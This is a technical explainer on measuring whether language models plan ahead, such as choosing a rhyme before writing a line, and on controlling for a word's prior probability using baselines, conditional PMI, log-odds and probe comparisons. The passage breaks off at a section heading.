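# Controlling for prior word probability in tests of whether language models plan ahead

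## What a planning claim says, and how a likely word can imitate a plan

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes sentences, poems or computer code by repeating that prediction, which doesn't require it to select a word before reaching it. Since 2025, however, several research groups have reported that some models select a later word, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, and then write the words that lead up to it. But the later word is often one that almost any sensible continuation would have reached. Controlling for prior word probability means estimating how likely the word was without a plan, and counting only the probability beyond that as evidence of planning.

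### Writing one token at a time

The unit that a model reads and writes is the token: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of them (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole line is therefore a product:

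P(line | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model never outputs a probability for the last word of a line it has not yet written. Researchers have to estimate that probability, for example by having the model write the line many times and counting how often each word ends it.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that attention brings in information from earlier positions, while a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Because attention reaches only backwards, whatever the model computes at the line break after the first line of a poem is available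 at every position of the second line, and a plan stored there could guide the whole line. But the words of the first line stay available too, so a model with no plan can use attention to retrieve the word it has to rhyme with when it gets to the end of the second line.

Researchers use several tools to read and alter hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a future word, from a hidden state. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses probes that compute softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* is a matrix and *b* is a vector, to turn a hidden state *h* into a probability for each candidate word. A feature is a direction in hidden states that tends to represent one concept. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder finds these directions *d* by learning to rebuild each hidden state as a sum, *h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, in which most of the weights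 *z* are zero on any given text.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model is generating. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) writes this as replacing *h* with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Ablation sets a feature or component to zero to see what the model does without it. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from a run on a different prompt. For example, a researcher might take the state at the line break after a line ending in "fright", paste it into a run on a poem with another rhyme, and check whether the second line now ends in "night".

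A successful probe shows only that information is present in the model's hidden state. Zhang and colleagues warn that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses that information. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Much of the argument about planning goes back to one couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

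The second line must rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a man has seized a carrot. There are two accounts of how the model writes a line that does both.

On the first account, the model improvises, choosing each word only when it is due. It writes "His hunger was like a starving" because each of those words follows well from the text before it. The rhyme affects its choice only at the last position. It chooses "rabbit" there because the word rhymes with "grab it", supplies the noun needed after "a starving", and names an animal that eats carrots, which fits the earlier mentions of a carrot and hunger.

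On the second account, the hidden state at the line break already represents "rabbit" before the model writes "His". That representation later causes the model to output "rabbit". It also makes the model more likely to write a comparison first, because an animal name naturally follows "like a starving".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and changing those features changed the line. The team had set out to show that the model improvised rather than planned, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work.

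Another model also produced a fitting rhyme, but apparently without planning it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which answered: "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched every step of the line for a feature that both pointed to a later word and influenced the words leading up to it, and found none. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the final position, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion (the man "had to" grab the carrot). Their working hypothesis is that the model improvised. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, got a compatible result with different poems and four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering changed the rhyme only when applied where the word was due or one token before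 it. Searches of this kind can miss a plan that the available features do not capture. Still, small models can apparently produce a fitting rhyme without planning, which makes it hard to treat such a rhyme as proof of a plan.

### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the definition of planning that is easiest to test. The target word is the word that the model is suspected of having planned, and the middle words are those between the supposed plan and the target. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model plans forward if it has an internal representation of the target word that causes it to output that word at position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write middle words that allow the target to follow. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when both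 conditions hold.

They require causal evidence because a model's future outputs can be predictable even when it isn't planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably read many future numbers from its hidden states, even though the task requires no planning.

Their example for the second, less obvious condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Suppose that the hidden state at "Texas" already represents Austin, and that ablating this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This is forward planning, with *k* = 2. But there is no backward planning, because the representation almost certainly does not affect the word in between, "is", which anyone could predict after "The capital of Texas" without having heard of Austin.

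For the couplet, the corresponding question is whether the representation of "rabbit" helped to produce the words before it, "His hunger was like a starving". If it did, the model chose those words to lead to "rabbit". If the words would have been the same without it, "rabbit" resembles "Austin", an answer the model computed early and kept until it was time to output it.

Other groups define planning differently, which matters when their verdicts differ. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, define forward planning as the creation of early representations that encode properties of a later word. They consider a causal effect on the output only when judging whether the planning succeeded. The encoded property may be just the rhyme family, a set of words that rhyme with each other, such as those ending in "-ight". Encoding a rhyme family is a weaker commitment than encoding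 a specific word, since the first line has already fixed the sound and the model need only carry it forward. Nainani and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which suppressing the representation must change the next token, change at least one further middle word and remove the target from the output. The Austin case is not planning of any kind by that standard.

### Why "rabbit" was likely anyway

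Many people who read only the first line of the couplet would guess that the second ends in "rabbit". Carrots suggest rabbits, and few English words rhyme with "grab it". Besides "rabbit", there are "habit", "inhabit" and then mostly verbs followed by "it", such as "nab it". A program trained to predict text may well make the same guess from the first line alone.

This is an observation about the prompt, not a measurement of any model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, a post on a personal blog, makes the same observation about the original study, suggesting that "carrot" had probably tilted the model towards "rabbit" over "habit". In later work at Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that translates hidden states into English descriptions, and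 applied it to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on the same couplet. The description of the line break mentions rabbits, habits and carrots, which they take as a sign of a plan to end on "rabbit". But a hidden state that held only the subject of the poem and the sound of its first line might produce much the same description.

A likely word can imitate a plan in more than one way. In the simplest case, the model would probably end the line with that word whether or not it had planned ahead. Suppose that a planning model would end this line with "rabbit" 70 times in 100, and an improvising model 60 times. Seeing "rabbit" then multiplies the odds in favour of planning by only 70/60, or about 1.2. If the improvising model would produce the word only once in 100 lines, the factor would be 70. A high prior probability isn't evidence against planning, since a planning model also has good reason to pick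 a likely word, but it makes the observation nearly useless for telling the two apart.

Early traces of the word are open to the same doubt. If the hidden state at the line break encodes the carrot and the sound of "grab it", a probe can learn that this combination usually ends in "rabbit", even if the model has not yet combined the two. More generally, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why a hidden state might be useful for later words. Under pre-caching, the model computes something for the sake of later tokens that is irrelevant to the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. Their experiments suggested that breadcrumbs explain the behavior of small models like GPT-2, and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. *Understanding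 the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, the more a feature looked like pre-caching, the less it contributed to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. That test used general text, where nothing forces a particular word at a particular place, so it doesn't show what happens in a poem.

The first line, about a man who had to grab a carrot, can make the middle words "hunger" and "starving" likely, and it can also make "rabbit" likely. The middle words can therefore seem to lead up to the rabbit, as they would under backward planning, even if the ending had no influence on them.

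A weakness of the improvisation account is that the line has to reach a point where a rhyme fits, and "like a starving" could as easily have led to "man" or "wolf". A model that ignored the ending until the last moment should fairly often reach a point where no rhyme fits. It is hard to say how often without testing, because poems in the training text may have taught the model which phrases tend to follow a line like the first one. Such phrases would leave room for the rhyme even if nothing in the model represented the rhyme in advance.

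### Where the prior probability comes from

The baseline probability of a target word is its probability in a stated context without the supposed plan. For "rabbit", this probability has at least three sources, and a control that removes one can leave the others in place.

Some words are likely just because they are common. Ma and Rui compared their probes with a unigram model, which predicts from word counts and ignores context. On ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than the unigram model in any of the three language models they tested, so word frequency could account for whatever those probes got right at that distance. Frequency does little to make "rabbit" likely, however, because the word is rare compared with "night" or "day".

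Topic affects a word's probability far more than its overall frequency does. A word that is rare in English can be common in texts about carrots, and a comparison with overall word counts will miss this. Replacing the carrot with a coat should remove most of the topic's effect on the probability of "rabbit" while leaving the rhyme unchanged.

The rest comes from the constraint of the task. Only a handful of words rhyme with "grab it", while dozens rhyme with "light", so the need to rhyme concentrates the probability on fewer words in the first case. Outside poetry, a constraint may leave only one answer. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's test sentences, four of five dogs leave, so the number remaining must be one.

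In the couplet, the carrot alone would allow "stew" or "garden", and the rhyme alone would allow "habit", but few words other than "rabbit" fit both. "Rabbit" is therefore a likely ending before the second line begins. A control has to establish whether a representation of "rabbit" at that point causes the model to write the word and to choose middle words that lead to it, beyond the effect that word frequency, the carrot and the rhyme would have in a model that had not settled on an ending.

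## Measuring how likely the word already was

Any such control needs a number for how likely "rabbit" already was, several words before the model reaches the end of the line.

### Adding up the routes to a word

Write *x* for the first line, *m* for the middle words and *w* for the target word. The model can reach the target by many different routes, and the baseline probability is the sum over all of them:

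P(*w* | *x*) = Σₘ P(*m* | *x*) × P(*w* | *x*, *m*)

Here P(*m* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes those middle words after the first line, and P(*w* | *x*, *m*) is the probability that the target comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the carrot line a model always writes one of three things. It writes "His hunger was like a starving" 50% of the time, and "rabbit" follows in 80% of those cases. It writes "His hunger was a powerful" 30% of the time, and "rabbit" follows in 1% of those. It writes "He hopped across the garden like a" the other 20% of the time, and "rabbit" follows in 60% of those. The baseline is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 52%. Using only the model's probability for "rabbit" after "like a starving" would give 80%. But that is the probability once the model has already written a line that leads to "rabbit", and the dispute is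 about whether it wrote the line for that reason.

A real model has far more than three routes. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a target *K* tokens ahead, the computation needed for the exact sum grows as *V* to the power *K* − 1. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model used in the paper, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a target six tokens ahead has about 3 × 10²³ routes, far too many to add up.

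The easy way to estimate the sum is to sample many lines and count their endings. If 520 lines out of 1,000 end in "rabbit", the estimate is 52%, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), here about 1.6 percentage points. Counting is unreliable for rare words. Maar and colleagues sampled 50 second lines for each first line, which is reasonable for whole rhyme families, especially as they pooled 20 first lines per family. But a single word with a true probability of 0.5% would be missing from all 50 lines about 78% of the time.

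A less wasteful method is to sample the middle words, record the probability that the model then gives to the target, and average those probabilities. A line that was about to end in "habit" still contributes to the estimate for "rabbit". This is a simple case of the importance sampling that Boyd and colleagues developed, in which the model generates only sequences that meet the condition of interest and each sequence gets a weight to correct for the restriction. When they estimated how soon a GPT-2 sentence would end, importance sampling had about a sixth of the variance of plain counting for the same computation. They also tried beam search, which gives only a lower bound because it follows only the most likely continuations. In Boyd's thesis, *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024), the median error for GPT-2 four tokens ahead was 82% of the reference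 value with beam search and 13% with importance sampling.

In a poem, the second line has no fixed length, and "rabbit" can appear in the middle of it without rhyming. The event to measure is therefore "rabbit" followed by the end of the line. One way to estimate its probability is to sample many lines and count how many have "rabbit" as the last word. Averaging the model's probabilities instead requires recording, at every position in every sampled line, the probability that "rabbit" comes next and the line then ends, and adding these up within each line before averaging across lines.

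The baseline also depends on the sampling settings. If the model always takes the most likely token, as in the original carrot example, it writes the same line every time, and the measured baseline can only be 0 or 1. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, which shifts the baseline in a way that is hard to predict. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) points out that sharpening the probabilities one token at a time generally does not have the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole sequences. It is safest to measure the baseline at the experiment's own settings.

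### Words of several tokens, and whole rhyme families

If the model's vocabulary splits "rabbit" into "rab" and "bit", the probability of the word is that of "rab" times that of "bit" after "rab". This product is slightly too large, because it also covers "rabbits". Many models attach the space between two words to the start of the following token, so nothing in "rab" and "bit" marks the end of the word. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) identifies this as a bug in common ways of computing word probabilities. The correction, which needs no extra run of the model, is to multiply the product by the probability that the token after "bit" starts a new word, and divide it by the probability, given only the text before "rab", that the next token starts a new word.

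When something visible marks the end of the word, a simpler method is to score the word and that marker together. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) did this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* to get probabilities for isolated words. They put each word in the sentence *The word is "…"* and scored it together with the closing quotation mark. At the end of a line of verse, the marker can be the line break or the full stop.

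Rhyme families are easier. A line has only one last word, so the probabilities of the family's members add up:

P(*R* | *x*) = Σ P(*w* | *x*), over all words *w* in the family *R*

To count rhymes this way, Maar and colleagues compiled word lists for ten rhyme families and used the other families to set the chance level for each. Dividing P(*w* | *x*) by P(*R* | *x*) gives the share of rhyming lines that end in *w*. If 90% of lines rhyme with "grab it" and 60% end in "rabbit", "rabbit" accounts for two-thirds of the rhymes. This ratio separates preparation for a sound from preparation for a particular word. An intervention that raises both percentages in proportion makes the model rhyme more often without increasing the share of "rabbit" relative to other rhymes such as "habit".

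### A ladder of baselines

P(*w* | *x*) is the probability of the word given everything in the first line. Researchers can also measure the word's probability given less information, and each time they add information, they rule out another alternative to the planning explanation.

| Baseline | How to measure it for "rabbit" | What it removes | What it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequency | Count the word in a large body of text | The word is common | Stock phrases, topic, rhyme |
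| N-gram | Count what follows the last few words, such as "like a starving" | The word completes a stock phrase | Topic and rhyme, where they come from further back |
| Same topic, no rhyme | Have the model write a second line that need not rhyme | The carrot suggests rabbits | Rhyme, and the combination of rhyme and topic |
| Full context | Have the model write many second lines after the original first line | Everything the first line makes likely | Middle words that happen to lead to the target |

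Word frequency is the easiest baseline to obtain, and Ma and Rui used it to judge their probes. But word counts from a body of text describe English usage, and a model can favour some words more than that usage would predict. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) found biases specific to each model. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet someone had shifted the original text. A random string is no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, yet all three models tested favoured some shifts over others, and the pattern differed between models. A comparable check for rhymes would be to give the model hundreds of unrelated first lines and count how often it ends the second line with "rabbit".

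The n-gram baseline has to be interpreted carefully because it depends on the middle words. If "rabbit" is likely after "like a starving", then the model writing "rabbit" there is weak evidence that it planned ahead. But backward planning is still possible, because the model could have written "like a starving" to set up "rabbit", which would also explain the high n-gram probability.

To separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the rhyme, a researcher could ask for a second line that doesn't rhyme. The model may rhyme anyway, since short lines in pairs usually do. It is more reliable to change the end of the first line from "had to grab it" to "had to seize it", which keeps the carrot but no longer calls for a rhyme with "-abbit". The model might then end fewer lines with "rabbit" only because it puts the word elsewhere in the line, so it is worth also counting the lines that mention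 a rabbit anywhere.

Topic and rhyme together can also raise a word's probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that the carrot without the rhyme gives "rabbit" a probability of 4%, and the rhyme without the carrot gives 15% (both invented). The two together could easily give 60%, since so few words fit both. Subtracting 4 and 15 from 60 would leave 41 percentage points that could be mistaken for planning but come from the combination of topic and rhyme. Only the full-context baseline accounts for this combination, but it comes from the model under test, so if that model plans, its planning has already influenced the baseline.

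### Probability in tasks with one right answer

A model writing poetry is free to choose its words, so we would expect it to favour likely ones. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the probability of the output matters even when a task has only one correct answer. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the probability of the hidden message should make no difference. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence, and 13% when it was a low-probability one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for such models, not that the models cannot do these tasks.

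Later work found that reasoning step by step shrinks the effect but does not remove it. Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time, and its accuracy still ranged from 26% for improbable letter strings such as "xcbrouw" to 70% for ordinary words such as "mariner". The same model was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason, did better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% to 92%, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens on the improbable answers. Both models are long out of date, and the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform. In planning tests, too, a model may hit a supposed target more often when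 the target is a likely word for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it plans.

Prabhakar and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts success or failure from several variables at once. Their variables included the log probability of the answer, the frequency of each cipher in web text and the number of steps needed to decode a letter. They concluded that probability, memorisation and the number of steps each affected accuracy. A planning study with several hundred target words could use a similar regression to estimate the effect of an intervention while controlling for word frequency, topic and rhyme.

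Such a regression compares different prompts, and a pattern across prompts may not hold within a single prompt. Zenn and Geiping tested eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks. They found that across different questions, a model's more probable answers were usually correct more often, but probability was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was correct. This is a reason for tests of planning to compare each target word with its own baseline after the same first line.

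### What the middle words add

A further quantity measures how much the middle words change the probability of the target once the first line has had its say. It is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the target and the middle words, given the first line:

PMI(*w*; *m* | *x*) = log P(*w* | *x*, *m*) − log P(*w* | *x*)

In the invented example with three routes, "rabbit" has a baseline probability of 52%. After "His hunger was like a starving", its probability rises to 80%, so the conditional PMI is about 0.4 (using natural logarithms). After "His hunger was a powerful", its probability falls to 1%, and the conditional PMI is about −4.

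*Back to the Future* (Upadhye and Futrell, 2025) applies the same measure, conditional PMI, to human speech. Earlier studies had found that speakers shorten a word when the words after it make it predictable, which might be a trace of planning. But those studies usually ignored what the speaker had already said. Upadhye and Futrell compare "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail" with a sentence about going to the post office to send packages through the mail. In both, "through the mail" makes "send" predictable. But in the post office sentence, the opening words already make "send" likely, so the later words add little and the conditional PMI is low. The value is negative when the later words make the word less likely. In a sentence about someone pouring gin into a laptop, "gin" is a good guess after "She poured the" but a worse one once the laptop is mentioned.

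The measure is a difference between two log probabilities. Both should come from the same model, because otherwise part of the difference would reflect chance variation in how the two models were trained. Upadhye and Futrell trained a small GPT-2 on transcripts of conversations, moving a randomly chosen word to the end of each utterance. The model reads only from left to right, so this taught it to predict the word from the text that originally came before and after it.

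They then ran two tests on recorded telephone calls. In the first, which covered about 436,000 words, speakers shortened a word more when it had a higher conditional PMI with what followed, after controlling for its frequency, its length, the speech rate and the earlier context. A cruder measure that treats earlier and later context as independent predicted the durations better, but adding conditional PMI improved the prediction further. The second test used 773 slips in which a speaker said one word and replaced it with another, as in "take accumulate your sick leave". Words were more likely to be slips if the earlier context made them likely, and less likely to be slips if they fitted the later context beyond what the earlier context predicted. In this test, the cruder measure added nothing once conditional PMI was included. A measure that combined the two kinds of predictability would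 have hidden their opposite effects on slips.

Carrying the method over to language models takes some caution, because conditional PMI is symmetric. The probability of the middle words and the target together can be split up in either order, and it follows that

log P(*w* | *x*, *m*) − log P(*w* | *x*) = log P(*m* | *x*, *w*) − log P(*m* | *x*)

The left side measures how much "like a starving" favours "rabbit". The right side measures how much likelier "like a starving" becomes if the line is going to end in "rabbit", which sounds much like backward planning. The two sides are equal, so a high value cannot show whether the model chose the middle words to suit the target or the target to suit the middle words. Upadhye and Futrell make the same point about their own data, even though they could assume that a speaker has a message in mind. An improvising model will also score above zero on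 average, because the average of conditional PMI over all the lines a model writes is the conditional mutual information, which is never negative and is zero only if the last word does not depend on the middle words.

A positive value therefore needs a baseline. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) deals with a similar problem in a benchmark where one model forecasts a hidden passage and another scores the passage with and without the forecast. Extra text might raise the score without being a forecast of anything, so Ranard compares the gain from the forecast with the gain from a stretch of recent context. For a couplet, the baseline might be middle words that the model wrote on the same topic without having to end on a rhyme.

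### Percentage points or log-odds

Once there is a baseline, it remains to decide how to measure a change from it, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose that a first line ends in "light", and that a researcher steers the model towards "night" in one experiment and towards "kite" in another. The numbers are invented:

| Target word | Baseline | After steering | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
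| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "night" | 30% | 42% | 12 | 0.5 |
| "kite" | 0.5% | 10% | 9.5 | 3.1 |

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Steering raised the probability of "night" by more percentage points than that of "kite", but it raised the log-odds of "kite" by about six times as much as those of "night".

Percentage points are a suitable measure of how often a plan changes what the model writes. In 1,000 poems, steering produced 120 more that end in "night" and 95 more that end in "kite", increases of 12 and 9.5 percentage points.

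Log-odds suit questions about how strongly something influences the model. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount *c* to one token's score raises that token's log-odds by exactly *c*, wherever it started. The score increase that took "kite" from 0.5% to 10% would have taken "night" from 30% to about 90%. The score increase that took "night" to 42% would have moved "kite" only to about 0.8%, which hardly anyone would notice in a sample of poems. The relationship is exact for one token at one step, but approximate for a word at the end of a line, because that word's probability is a sum over many middle words. Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of scale when they assume that a log-ratio of probabilities is a baseline preference plus the evidence in the prompt, so that subtracting the baseline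 leaves the evidence. That assumption would be questionable for percentages.

Maar and colleagues report some of their steering results as differences between logits. In one case, their unsteered model continued a line about a bird's wing with "where true joy will sing". Steering towards "-ight" made "bathed in golden light" more likely. The logit of "bathed" minus that of "where" rose from −14.5 to 3.4, so the odds of "bathed" over "where" went from about one in two million to about 30 to one. Percentages would not show how unlikely "bathed" was before steering, because one in two million and one in two thousand both look like zero.

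Log-odds magnify errors in small baselines. A word with a true probability of 0.5% should appear about five times in 1,000 lines, but by chance it might appear twice or nine times. The measured change for "kite" could then be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.0, or infinite if the word never appeared. For rare targets, averaging the model's probabilities is much safer than counting occurrences.

A word with a baseline of 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points, however strong the plan. Conditional PMI also has a ceiling, because P(*w* | *x*, *m*) cannot exceed 1. For a word with a baseline of 80%, the maximum is 0.22. Log-odds have no upper limit, but a large change in them can still rest on only a few lines. Going from 98% to 99.5% raises the log-odds by 1.4, but in 200 lines it reduces the number of misses only from about four to one.

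McCoy and colleagues found that o1 seemed equally good at common and rare versions of several tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, but its scores were too high to show a difference. When they made the sorting harder by starting every word with the letter *i*, o1 did substantially better on the common version. On another task, making acronyms, the scores were 100% and 99.9%, but o1 used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. A null result for "rabbit" could also be due to a ceiling effect, so a researcher would learn more from a target word that starts out unlikely.

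## Reading a future word from hidden states, and what to compare it with

The baselines so far describe what a model writes. Many researchers instead test whether a probe can predict the target word from the model's hidden states before the model writes it. These tests also need a baseline, because a likely word is easy to predict from almost anything that reflects the context.

### Training a probe on a later word

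Suppose that researchers want to know whether the hidden state at a line break already contains the word that will end the next line. They collect about a thousand first lines, have the model complete each one, and note the last word of each completion. That word is the label, even if a human poet would have picked a better one. They also save the hidden state *h* at the line break, at one layer, for every poem. Training then adjusts the probe's weights to minimise

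loss = −Σᵢ log P_probe(*w*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the word that the model wrote at the end of poem *i*. The loss is small when the probe gives those words high probabilities. Finally, the researchers test the probe on poems that they kept out of the training, and repeat the procedure for other layers and positions.

A probe can learn to predict a future word that the model itself does not represent. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Once it has written 6, its hidden state must represent 6 in some form for the model to continue with 8. A probe for the number three places later only has to learn that 6 goes with 12, 8 with 14, and so on. It can be right every time even if the 12 exists only in the probe's weights. A probe that predicts "rabbit" may likewise have learned to combine the model's information about the carrot and the rhyme, without the model having represented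 "rabbit".

### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to decode tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state. They knew of no earlier work that had tried this. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York". The hidden state at "in" must help to produce "New", and they wanted to know whether "York" could also be decoded from it.

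They trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and tested them on 1,000 others. At the middle layer for which they give a breakdown, the probes identified the token after next about 25% of the time. A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, was right 20.1% of the time, so the hidden state helped only a little.

Pal and colleagues reached a much higher accuracy, more than 48% for the token after next, by pasting the hidden state into GPT-J while it processed an unrelated prompt. They had optimised this prompt to bring out whatever the state contained. However, the model also receives the tokens in between, so its input already includes "New" when it has to produce "York". A language model can often predict "York" from "New" without the pasted state, which makes the bigram model a weak baseline for this method. Pasting in a hidden state from an irrelevant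 text and measuring how far the accuracy fell would have been more informative.

The test also favoured predictable text, because it used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. In those places, the optimised prompt was right 26% of the time when the model was least confident of its next token and 95% when it was most confident. We would expect this pattern if much of the success came from words that were likely anyway. Pal and colleagues had no such baseline for tokens further ahead, and they did not describe their results as planning.

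### Which animal will be in the story

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did use the word. By their definition, a model plans its response if a probe can predict some property of the whole response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They tested eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, half of them tuned to follow instructions, on six properties:

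- the length of the response;
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem;
- the animal that appears in a story;
- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question after an explanation;
- whether an answer to a hard question will be correct;
- whether the model's verdict on a statement will match the facts.

Predicted and actual response lengths had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.85 in the instruction-tuned models, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The correlation fell to between 0.47 and 0.64 when the probe was tested on a different set of prompts. On the last four properties, the probes beat random guessing, which would get one animal in four right.

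Random guessing is a weak baseline. Dong and colleagues balanced their data so that each animal was equally common, which removes the advantage of a word that is frequent overall, but nothing in their setup removes the influence of the prompt. Anyone who reads "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" can tell that the answer will be longer than the answer to a question about a capital city. Similarly, a story that opens beside a pond is likely to include a duck or a frog.

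Dong and colleagues discuss one such shortcut. If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting French. They therefore wrote prompts that make the model explain itself before it answers, so that the next token doesn't reveal the answer. This prevents the probe from relying on the next token, but it could still rely on cues in the prompt. They also asked the models to forecast their own responses, and the forecasts were much worse than the probes' predictions. That comparison is little help in judging how much the prompt reveals, because models of this size may be bad at answering questions about themselves. A classifier trained on the text of the prompts would have been a better comparison. Dong and colleagues leave the question of whether the models use the information the probes found to future research.

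Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They then used a probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first.

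Next they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's hidden states at the last token with the second's. They replaced them at every layer, which guaranteed that the model's next token would be the one from the second prompt. If the last position also held the choice of animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model, and usually the animal did not change.

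The swap does not rule out planning, because the model could still attend to the first prompt's opening sentence, and a plan could be stored at some earlier position. But Hanna and Ameisen find planning unlikely here, partly because the middle words do little to prepare for the animal. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but the same words would suit a cat or a mouse equally well. If the opening sentence simply makes one animal likely, that would also explain why the model produces the same animal after the swap.

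### The last word of a couplet

The probing experiments in *Where's the Plan?* include more comparisons. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,200 passages of ordinary text, where probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than predictions from word frequency. They then took 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, cut off the second lines, and had open models from three families complete them. The rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at the line break predicted it far better than the control probes predicted a token at the same distance.

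That contrast shows that a linear probe cannot extract just any word from eight tokens away, but not that the models had chosen their rhymes. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme, so it is much easier to guess than a random word in a web page, and this higher baseline probability could account for the higher score. A closer comparison would be the last words of unrhymed lines on the same subjects. Another would be a lookup table that gives the rhyme the model most often pairs with each first line's last word.

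The experiment contains something close to such a table. Ma and Rui also trained probes on the last word of the first line, and these did well even in the early layers. Ma and Rui attribute this to the word's identity, which the model represents from the start. A probe that predicts "night" from an early representation of "fright" does roughly what the lookup table would do.

Comparing positions avoids part of this problem. At the first token of the second line, the model has all the information it had at the line break, plus one more token. If hidden states only accumulated information, a probe there should do at least as well as one at the line break. In the Gemma-3 family it did worse, and the gap widened with size, from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion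 parameters but clear in the largest models, at 32 and 70 billion.

Both positions can draw on the same first line, so the likelihood of the rhyme cannot by itself explain why the rhyme is easier to read at the line break. Ma and Rui warn that attention alone may explain this. If the model attends strongly from the line break to the rhyme word, the line break will pick up information about the rhyme even if the model never uses it later. When they tested for this by patching, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. They also point out that couplets from a single model may have regularities that inflate any probe's scores.

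### Did the probe do the work?

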